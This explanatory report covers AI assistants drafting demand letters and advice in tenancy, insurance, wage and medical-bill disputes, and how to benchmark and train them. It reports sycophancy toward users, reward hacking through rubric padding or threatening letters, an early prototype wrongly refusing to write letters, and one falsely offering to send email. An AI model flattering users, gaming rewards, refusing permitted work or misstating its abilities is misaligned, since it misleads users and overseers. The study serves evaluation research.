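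A landlord who looks for advice after getting the letter may well find reasons to pay. Nolo's *California Landlord's Guide to Security Deposit Disputes in Small Claims Court* tells landlords who missed the 21-day deadline to make things right if they can, and otherwise to seek a reasonable compromise. The tenant should therefore expect an offer below $2,000 and decide beforehand what she would accept. Going to court would take her more than a morning, because the court won't collect the money for her if she wins, as Disability Rights California's *A Guide to Small Claims Court* warns.

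#### The insurance denial

Suppose a California patient's insurer refuses to cover a scan, calling it medically unnecessary. She depends on the insurer for coverage, but the people who decide appeals have no power over her housing or working hours, and the insurer can't lawfully cancel her policy because she appealed. By pressing the claim, she mostly risks wasted effort. A mildly worded letter is riskier, because an email saying she is "disappointed" might not start the formal process.

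Under a plan that California regulates, she normally has 180 days to file a formal complaint, called a grievance. The insurer has 30 days to answer, or three days if her health is in serious danger. If it refuses again, she can apply within six months for an Independent Medical Review, in which outside doctors decide whether she needs the scan. The review is free, and the insurer must follow the decision.

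The assistant should first ask to see the patient's denial letter, because it gives the insurer's reason and the deadline for appealing. It should also ask where her insurance comes from, because many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and only hire an insurer to run the plan. Federal rules cover those plans, and the outside review process is different. Her doctor's answer to the insurer's stated reason will probably matter more than anything the assistant writes. Overall success rates for appeals are a poor guide to her own chances.

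#### The unpaid wages

A good first step for the employee who is $50 short every week is to write, "My payslip shows 36 hours, but I worked 39. Could you correct it?" This records the facts and lets the employer fix an honest mistake without embarrassment. If nothing changes, the next letter can list every underpaid week and cite the law.

The assistant should ask whether the worker has a union. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, found that only 1.4% of retail and food workers whose employers broke the rules reported it to a state or federal agency. Unionisation was associated with a reporting rate eight times higher. Other differences between union and non-union workplaces may explain part of the gap, but a union can complain on behalf of several people, which makes it harder for the employer to punish one of them.

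Workers can file wage claims with California's Labor Commissioner without a lawyer, but they may wait years for a decision. The law sets a limit of 135 days, and the California State Auditor found that the agency took a median of 854. California Rural Legal Assistance's *Delays at California Labor Commissioner's Office Incentivize Employer Wage Theft* (2026) reports that none of the organisation's 472 clients since 2018 got a decision within the legal limit. Settlements became less common as the delays grew, perhaps because employers see little reason to pay now when a decision is two years away.

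A person who wins a claim may not receive the full amount owed. The Los Angeles Times' *State audit finds major backlog of wage theft claims in California* (2024) reports that workers who asked the state for help collecting their wages received the full amount only 12% of the time. Their employers were probably harder to collect from than most, since workers whose employers paid promptly didn't need the state's help.

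For a small sum, small claims court may be quicker. If the employee plans to leave, she could also wait until she has a new job, since most California wage claims have a three-year limit. The limit runs separately for each payday, so if she waits too long, she will lose her claims for the earliest ones.

#### The hospital bill

A patient should find out whether the bill is wrong or correct but unaffordable before deciding how firm to be. If the itemised bill includes a test she never had, she can name the charge and ask the hospital to remove it. If her insurer should have paid, she should appeal to the insurer and ask the hospital to pause the account in the meantime.

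If the bill is correct but she can't pay it, a demand would be pointless, but a well-prepared application for help could save her thousands of dollars. California hospitals must let patients apply for free or discounted care if their income is at or below 400% of the federal poverty level and they are uninsured or have high medical costs. A hospital generally can't sue such a patient in the first 180 days after it sends the bill. The application should be warm and factual, with proof of income, but the assistant should still mention her right to apply.

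### When to ask a question first

An assistant should ask a question before drafting a letter only if the answer would change the letter. Ross (2026), in *AI & tenancy advice*, a post for an Australian tenants' organisation, shows the risk of not asking. Ross asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about a landlord in New South Wales who wants to move back in and has given 41 days' notice by text. The correct notice period is 60 or 90 days, depending on the tenant's fixed-term contract. Only Gemini explained that it needed to know more. The other two gave the impression that the period was always 90 days.

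All three assistants offered to help write back to the landlord. Ross warns that mistakes can compound at that point. A tenant with a six-month contract could confidently but wrongly tell her landlord that the law requires 90 days. ChatGPT also seemed to treat disputing the notice at the tribunal as her next step, though tenants rarely need to do that, since they don't have to move without a tribunal order. The test used one question and free products, so it can't show how often assistants make such errors.

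An assistant can also ask too many questions. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *A prototype report on an AI-Powered Drafting of Reasonable Accommodation Demand Letters* (2025) describes a tool for disabled tenants who need an exception from a landlord, such as permission to keep a service dog. An early version had a script of more than 100 questions, which users found tedious. The team later built a narrower tool that collects the facts for one kind of letter and then drafts the letter.

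For most disputes, a few questions would cover the biggest risks:

- Do you still live there, work there or need treatment from them?
- Have you received court papers or a letter with a deadline?
- What would you like to happen?

The assistant can add one question about the most likely defence, such as unpaid rent. If the user ignores the questions and asks for the letter, the assistant can write it and state its assumptions above the draft.

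### When to offer two drafts

Offering two drafts helps when the facts are clear but how hard to press depends on how much the user values the relationship or fears reprisal. For the neighbour with the $2,000 overcharge, one draft could ask the landlord to check the rent against the legal cap and suggest a phone call, while the other could state the overcharge and ask for repayment by a set date. The assistant should tell her in a sentence what each draft risks, and mention that she could also wait.

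Both drafts should preserve her legal position. If the gentle version calls the overcharge "probably my misunderstanding", it weakens her claim, and she may choose it for its tone without realizing this. Disability Rights California's *Retaliation by your Landlord* advises tenants to protect themselves by putting things in writing, keeping copies and continuing to pay rent, and she can do all of that whichever draft she sends.

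A second draft would mostly give the tenant who has moved out more to read. The assistant can write the firm letter, explain in a sentence why it chose a firm tone, and offer to soften the letter.

### When to send the user to a lawyer or advice agency

An assistant should advise the user to consult someone with legal training before she sends anything if the dispute involves an eviction or debt lawsuit, a dismissal from a job, a settlement agreement that asks her to give up claims, or a risk that the other side could use her immigration status against her. A serious injury or a very large sum also justifies waiting for legal advice, if there is time. If she fears violence, her safety comes first, and sending a demand may be the wrong step.

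When an assistant refers the user to someone else, it should explain why and suggest what to ask. For example, it could tell a worker, "This agreement would end your right to claim the unpaid overtime, so ask an employment lawyer whether $3,000 is enough before you sign." That gives her a reason to make the call, whereas "Talk to a lawyer" is easy to ignore.

Many people who call legal aid won't get through. The legal-aid organisation that worked with Stanford, in San Bernardino County, California, serves about 9,000 to 10,000 people a year through its hotline and misses an estimated 15,000 more calls. The assistant should therefore keep helping after it makes a referral. It can work out the deadline, help the user file a basic response on time if nobody calls back, and put the facts on one page for the adviser. In the Stanford design, the lawyer needs only 10 to 20 minutes to check a letter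 that once took hours, though this is the team's estimate, not a measured result.

Courts and tribunals may also limit what an assistant can prepare. Ross notes that the tribunal in New South Wales lets people use AI to draft submissions or put events in order, but not to write witness statements or other evidence meant to reflect a person's own account. An assistant should check for such a rule before helping with a document for a hearing, because the tribunal could reject a statement the assistant wrote, even if the same text would have been fine in a letter to the landlord.

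## How could calibrated advocacy be trained and tested?

Calibrated advocacy is help whose firmness depends on the strength of the claim, the stakes, the risks and the user's aims. Developers who want an assistant to provide it need a way to measure it, but most legal benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure something easier. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) points out that a benchmark question reaches the model after a lawyer has put the facts in order and cut those that don't matter. A tenant who types out the whole history of her dispute with a landlord has done neither. A high score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model can help her, even if it is a good guide to how well it can help a lawyer.

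### Exam questions and real messages

To see how much the tidying matters, Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams, and made them messier without changing the law or the facts. In some versions they added a typing error every two, three or four words. In others they put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before and after the question, or inserted two such sentences between consecutive sentences of the question. They gave the clean and messy questions to three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini.

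Typos generally lowered accuracy, though more typos did not always lower it further. The models' ranking also changed, so the best model for a tidy question may not be the best for a messy one.

Lou and Shin present this as a small demonstration. With 100 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so chance could explain some of the reshuffling. The models are old, and few people mistype every other word. On the other hand, scenery is easy to ignore, and a tenant is more likely to add a dispute about a parking space, which could seem relevant. Lou and Shin expect that kind of clutter to do more damage.

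The experiment also left every necessary fact in the question. Real users often leave some out.

### Noticing what is missing

Suppose the tenant with the missing deposit doesn't mention that she left owing a month's rent. An assistant that writes a firm letter immediately has to assume she owed nothing, so the letter will demand too much. To judge how firm the letter should be, the assistant has to notice that she hasn't said whether she owed rent, and ask her.

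*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Chinese civil cases. In a pilot study, 16 students read about a real case for two minutes and then wrote from memory to an imaginary legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the details that mattered to the dispute, and the other students included 68.1%. When the researchers gave three advanced models questions with such gaps, the models told the user that something important was missing only 4% to 7% of the time. More than a third of the time, they simply predicted the verdict.

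The full benchmark has a complete and an incomplete version of each of 432 cases, and compares the model's predictions with the court's actual decisions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the court, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Claude Opus 5, the best of the ten models, scored 0.43 on the incomplete versions and 0.65 on the complete ones. When it could question a simulated user for up to three rounds, it scored 0.52, which closed about 40% of the gap between the two scores.

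In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.56 after questions that drew out the missing facts, but 0.39 after questions that didn't, which is lower than its score when it asked nothing. Models were worst at asking useful questions when the dispute was about an amount of money, as many deposit disputes are.

The simulated users in the main test answered every question cooperatively. Real people may leave sooner. In interviews reported by Stanford Legal Design Lab (2024), 43 people used a chatbot to deal with a fictional eviction notice. They entered 1.6 prompts on average, and one person typed only "renters rights". Their trust in the chatbot still rose, from 2.3 to 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. A realistic test should therefore assess the assistant's first reply and count unnecessary questions as well as missing ones.

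### How lawyers can score a letter

A letter can't be graded with an answer key like a multiple-choice question, so many newer benchmarks use rubrics, which are checklists that experts write for each task. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), the largest public rubric benchmark for law and finance when it came out, lawyers wrote between 10 and 30 criteria for each of 500 legal tasks. Nearly half of the tasks are questions from non-experts. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a harmful statement can cancel out several good ones.

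A short, invented rubric for the deposit letter could look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks for the full $2,000 | 9 |
| States the 21-day rule | 8 |
| Sets a date for payment | 5 |
| Mentions the photographs | 3 |
| Demands more than the facts support | −7 |
| Threatens arrest | −10 |

The firm letter from the start of the dispute scores 22 out of 25, losing three points because it leaves out the photographs. The "no rush at all" letter scores zero. The letter demanding $10,000 by tomorrow scores −12 rather than −17 because the rubric gives five points for setting a date. That criterion should have required a reasonable date.

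Good grading criteria are expensive. For *LexRubric* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, three experts in turn wrote or revised the model answer and checklist for each task. Each received $44 to $74, for a total of roughly $130 to $220 a task. A developer could have a language model write the criteria instead, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made automated judges about 27% more accurate.

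Lawyers disagree even when they grade answers with a rubric. Akyürek and colleagues found only moderate agreement between two experts grading the same answers, and about the same level of agreement between the experts and the better automated graders.

Lawyers may find it easier to choose between two letters than to score each against a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to produce work at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 commercial legal tasks. Practising lawyers scored some of the work against rubrics and compared other pieces in pairs. The comparisons reproduced the intended order far better than the rubric scores did (average rank correlation of 0.91 versus 0.15) and took less than half the time. The advantage was smaller for single judgments, where comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%.

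Former lawyers at large firms wrote these tasks as hypothetical examples of their work, and the researchers used different prompts to create the quality levels. Comparisons may not work as well for demand letters, because a lawyer comparing two drafts could prefer the more forceful one without noticing that the claim is weak. A rubric at least requires the lawyer to check the strength of the claim.

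Ratings can also reward length. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Hemrajani (2025) had 50 law students rate work by five models and a junior lawyer on a complaint about an insect in a drink, without telling them who had written what. The lawyer's advice got lower scores than any model's, and Hemrajani suspects its brevity was one reason. Hemrajani chose the models in April 2024, and newer ones have replaced them, but raters who value thoroughness may still push a model towards writing three pages when a tenant needs a letter her landlord will read.

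### Standards for the public

A legal tool for the public needs some tests that a lawyer's tool doesn't, because a tenant on her own may not catch mistakes that a lawyer probably would. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing whether a public tool prevents foreseeable mistakes, such as missing a deadline, filing in the wrong place or relying on another state's law.

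Margaret Hagan, who leads Stanford's Legal Design Lab, has worked on such standards for several years. In a 2023 evaluation that Hemrajani describes, people rated ChatGPT on 16 criteria, and Hagan concluded that it could sometimes help but was generally of limited use. In a 2024 paper, she argues for "human-centred" standards, which reflect both what people with legal problems want from these tools and what lawyers think those people need.

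Each letter drafted by Stanford Legal Design Lab's prototype for disabled tenants had to contain no invented facts or law, state the law correctly, cover every key point, and have a "firm but not aggressive" tone. The lab says lawyers at its legal-aid partner thought the drafts were about 80% to 90% ready to send and asked for small changes, such as an offer to provide a doctor's note.

Early versions of the model sometimes replied that they couldn't write a letter, so the students had to state in the instructions that writing one was allowed. Another version offered to email the landlord, though it couldn't send email.

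The lab doesn't report how many letters the lawyers reviewed, and law students played some of the clients. There is no record of how any tenant fared. The prototype also didn't cover the hardest decision, whether a client should send a letter, which the students left to a lawyer. A general assistant has to help with that decision too, and a test of finished letters can't show how well it does that.

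### One dispute, several versions

Calibrated advocacy could be tested with matched prompts. The tester writes several versions of one dispute that differ in a single respect, gives each to the assistant and compares the results. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in *DLawBench* by varying the client's manner, but they scored the interview and a legal memo. Here, the tester would score the letter and the advice that comes with it.

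| What changes | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | No statement after 21 days, or a prompt statement and burns in the carpet | Firmness rises with merit |
| Mood | "I'm furious" or "sorry to bother you" | Firmness stays the same |
| User group | A different name, gender or first language | Firmness stays the same |
| Side | The tenant or the landlord asks | The letters differ, but the account of the law doesn't |
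| Exposure to retaliation | The user has moved out or still lives there | The advice on risk and timing changes, and the user still learns about the right |

Lawyers would rate each letter's firmness from 1 to 5 without seeing the request, since an angry request might affect their ratings. A letter gets 1 if it only mentions the deposit, 2 if it asks for the money and 3 if it also states the legal right to it. It gets 4 if it adds an exact sum and a deadline, and 5 if it also names the formal step that will follow. The lawyers would mark insults, false statements and inflated sums separately, so that a letter that threatens arrest isn't rated as especially firm.

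In a hypothetical test, letters for strong claims average 4.2 points and letters for weak claims 2.1. This 2.1-point gap is desirable because it shows the assistant responding to merit. Grouped by the user's mood, the same letters average 3.6 for angry users and 2.7 for timid ones. This 0.9-point gap is undesirable because the facts are the same. Mood has more than 40% as much influence as merit, but the overall average of 3.15 looks moderate and doesn't show this.

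The tester should also look at each combination, because very different assistants can produce these same averages:

| | Strong, angry | Strong, timid | Weak, angry | Weak, timid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 4.65 | 3.75 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| Assistant B | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Assistant A lets users' moods affect its letters whether their claims are strong or weak. Assistant B treats people with strong claims the same whatever their mood, but writes much firmer letters for people with weak claims when they are angry, so a developer would need to fix different things in each assistant.

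The versions that differ in the user's mood must contain the same instructions. If the timid tenant says she wants to stay friends with her landlord, she has expressed an aim, and a softer letter may be right. Sympathy also shouldn't replace the help she asked for. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) is a benchmark for that failure, and one of its prompts comes from a tenant whose landlord has been entering the flat.

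A developer could test whether it matters which side is asking by using a method from *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026). Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes and always showed the model both parties' accounts, changing only the order and which account was labelled "my side" or "their side". GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side on average, but leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so a developer should report how many disputes show a large gap in either direction.

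The advice that accompanies the letter should also be scored. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) rates a referral to a lawyer as strong if the chatbot tells the user to consult one, weak if it mentions this as an option, and absent otherwise. How strong the referral should be depends on the case. A strong referral makes sense for a worker about to sign away a claim, but could discourage a tenant from sending a simple letter about $2,000. The same audit counts drafting a tailored court document as unauthorised practice of law, so an assistant could score badly for giving the help that a self-represented litigant needs.

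### Scoring a stated chance

An assistant's letter may be suitably firm while its advice is too optimistic. If it tells users how likely they are to succeed, a tester can check those figures with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated chance and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated chance of success, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the claim succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. An assistant that gives a claim an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the claim succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

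Suppose ten people ask about their claims and seven succeed. A flattering assistant tells all ten that they have a 95% chance. Its average squared error is (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) ÷ 10, or about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by telling everyone 50%. An assistant that tells everyone 70% scores 0.21. A third assistant tells five people 90%, and all five win. It tells four people 50%, and two win. It tells the last person 10%, and that person loses. This assistant scores about 0.11 because it distinguishes strong claims from weak ones.

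An assistant can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating the real chance. If it states a chance of p and the real chance is q, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², where lower is better. The slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest when p = q.

The tester has to define success beforehand, for example as receiving the full sum within 60 days. Published judgments such as those in *LexPilot* provide known outcomes, but they cover only disputes that reached a decision, and a model may have been trained on them. To include claims that end with a letter rather than a decision, the tester would have to follow new disputes.

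The assistant's stated chances can also be used to test for flattery. If it tells a tenant that she has a 70% chance of getting her deposit back, and tells her landlord, who describes the same facts, that he has a 70% chance of keeping it, at least one estimate is too high, because the two add up to 140%.

### Teaching a model to follow merit

The simplest way to change an assistant's behavior is to give it an instruction, but a general instruction can make it overcorrect. GPT-4.1 leaned towards the user by an average of 9.3 points on a log-odds scale. When Christian and Mazor told it not to be sycophantic or biased towards the user, it leaned against the user by 5.9 points. An assistant that overcorrected like this could understate the tenant's strong claim just because it was hers.

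Showing the model the answer a copy of itself had given without knowing which party was the user worked better. The model followed the copy's answer in 79% of cases and became less biased, though it was still more likely to accept answers that favoured the user. An assistant could judge a claim the same way before drafting, by sending a copy the dates and documents without the user's name or mood. The copy would still have only one side's facts, so the assistant would still need to ask about unpaid rent.

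Developers can also train the model to follow a written principle such as "anger is not evidence". They would produce many pairs of disputes that match except that one user is angry and the other timid, and teach the model to write both users letters with the same legal content. The examples need to include weak claims as well as strong ones. If every tenant in the training set is in the right, the model will learn to write firm letters for tenants, whatever the facts.

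Rubric scores can be used as a reward for further training. The model writes several letters, a grader scores them, and training makes letters like the high-scoring ones more likely. The same rubric can be used for a dispute across all moods and user groups, so fewer rubrics have to be written. But a model may learn to score well by mentioning as many statutes, deadlines and agencies as possible. Deducting points for irrelevant law would help, as would having lawyers regularly compare pairs of whole letters to check whether the higher-scoring ones are actually better.

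Practice against simulated opponents could teach a model what a rubric misses, such as how to answer a landlord who offers $500. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) instructs simulated advocates to make the strongest argument they can while staying "honest and faithful" to the facts, and that instruction would suit both sides here. Some of the simulated landlords should have forgotten the deadline, and some should be stubborn. Others should be right, because a model trained only against landlords who owe money would not learn when to advise a user to stop.

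### When the reward is wrong

Assistants also learn from what people like. Developers commonly train a preference model to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, and use its predictions as a reward. A tenant may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that says her landlord is a crook and her case is watertight, weeks before she knows whether the advice was any good.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this problem in Anthropic's own data. They searched conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user comes away with false beliefs, adopts value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate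 or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Users gave lower ratings than average to conversations that showed they had already acted, often with regret. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed the error. The tenant with the burned carpet would be in that position if an assistant convinced her that she was owed $6,000.

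The researchers then directly tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The preference model picked the best answer from larger and larger sets of these answers, which shows what training on its preferences would encourage. Its choices did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

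That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it offers little protection, because a reward that neither favors nor penalizes a fault won't train it away. The size of the problem in legal disputes is unknown, since the prompts were artificial, the grader was sometimes inconsistent, and presumably few of the conversations were about deposits. It is probably safest to use approval for things a user can judge at once, such as whether the letter is clear and sounds like her, and to have lawyers judge the strength of the claim.

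Rewarding the model for winning would avoid flattery but could encourage bluster. Suppose an honest letter gets a simulated landlord to pay $2,000 in 60 cases out of 100, an average of $1,200 per case. A letter that threatens arrest and demands $6,000 frightens him into paying $3,000 in 70 cases, an average of $2,100. A model rewarded for the amount recovered will learn to write the threatening letter.

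Counting only the money the tenant was owed doesn't solve this, because the threatening letter works more often and would still earn an average of $1,400. The developer has to disqualify letters with false claims or improper threats, however much they recover, and count money that was never owed as a loss. Real outcomes are also a noisy reward. Yang and colleagues note that a strong legal brief can fail on bad facts while a weaker one wins because the law is clear, and the same must be true of demand letters.

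### A trial with real disputes

Researchers would need a randomised field trial to find out whether a calibrated assistant leaves people better off, because none of these tests can show that. The trial would resemble those of lawyers in eviction cases but start much earlier, when somebody first asks for help.

Researchers could recruit people with a current dispute with a landlord, insurer, employer or hospital, and randomly assign each person the ordinary assistant or the calibrated one. Before anyone drafts anything, lawyers who don't know which assistant a person has would estimate what that person is owed. The researchers would follow everyone, including those who never send a letter. If they measured results only for people who sent letters, an assistant that discouraged everyone with a difficult case would score very well.

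A second randomization could isolate the effect of the letter's wording. Users of the calibrated assistant who have no preference about tone would all learn their rights and deadlines in the chat, then be randomly given either a friendly or a firm first draft. Researchers would finally have a direct comparison of the two kinds of letter, and no one would lose a claim because the experiment withheld information. People facing eviction or violence should go straight to human help instead of joining the experiment.

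The main results to record would be:

- money recovered, as a share of what the person was owed
- whether tenants still have their homes and employees their jobs after a year
- retaliation, such as a rent rise, cut hours or a dismissal
- regret, including regret about having done nothing
- money the other side paid but didn't owe

The size of the trial would depend largely on retaliation. If 40% of people recover their money with the ordinary assistant and 50% with the calibrated one, researchers would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a rise in retaliation from 5% to 8%, they would need about 1,050 in each group, all still renting from or working for the other party. With a smaller trial, researchers could easily find that firm letters recover more money but miss that some people lost their homes because of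 them. An independent committee should therefore check the results during the trial and have the power to stop it.

People who lose a home or a job are the hardest to reach afterwards, so researchers should ask for a second contact at the start and check court records for evictions. To measure regret, they could ask after a week and again after six months, "Would you send the same letter again?" Comparing those answers with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down each person gave on the day would show how far approval can be trusted as a training reward. Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials and for training that takes account of longer-term results.

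A trial that randomises individuals would not show how landlords behave once they all expect such letters. To study that, a developer could introduce the calibrated assistant in some cities several months before others, much as New York phased in free lawyers by ZIP code. Researchers could then see whether landlords in the early cities start returning deposits on time or learn to ignore the letters.
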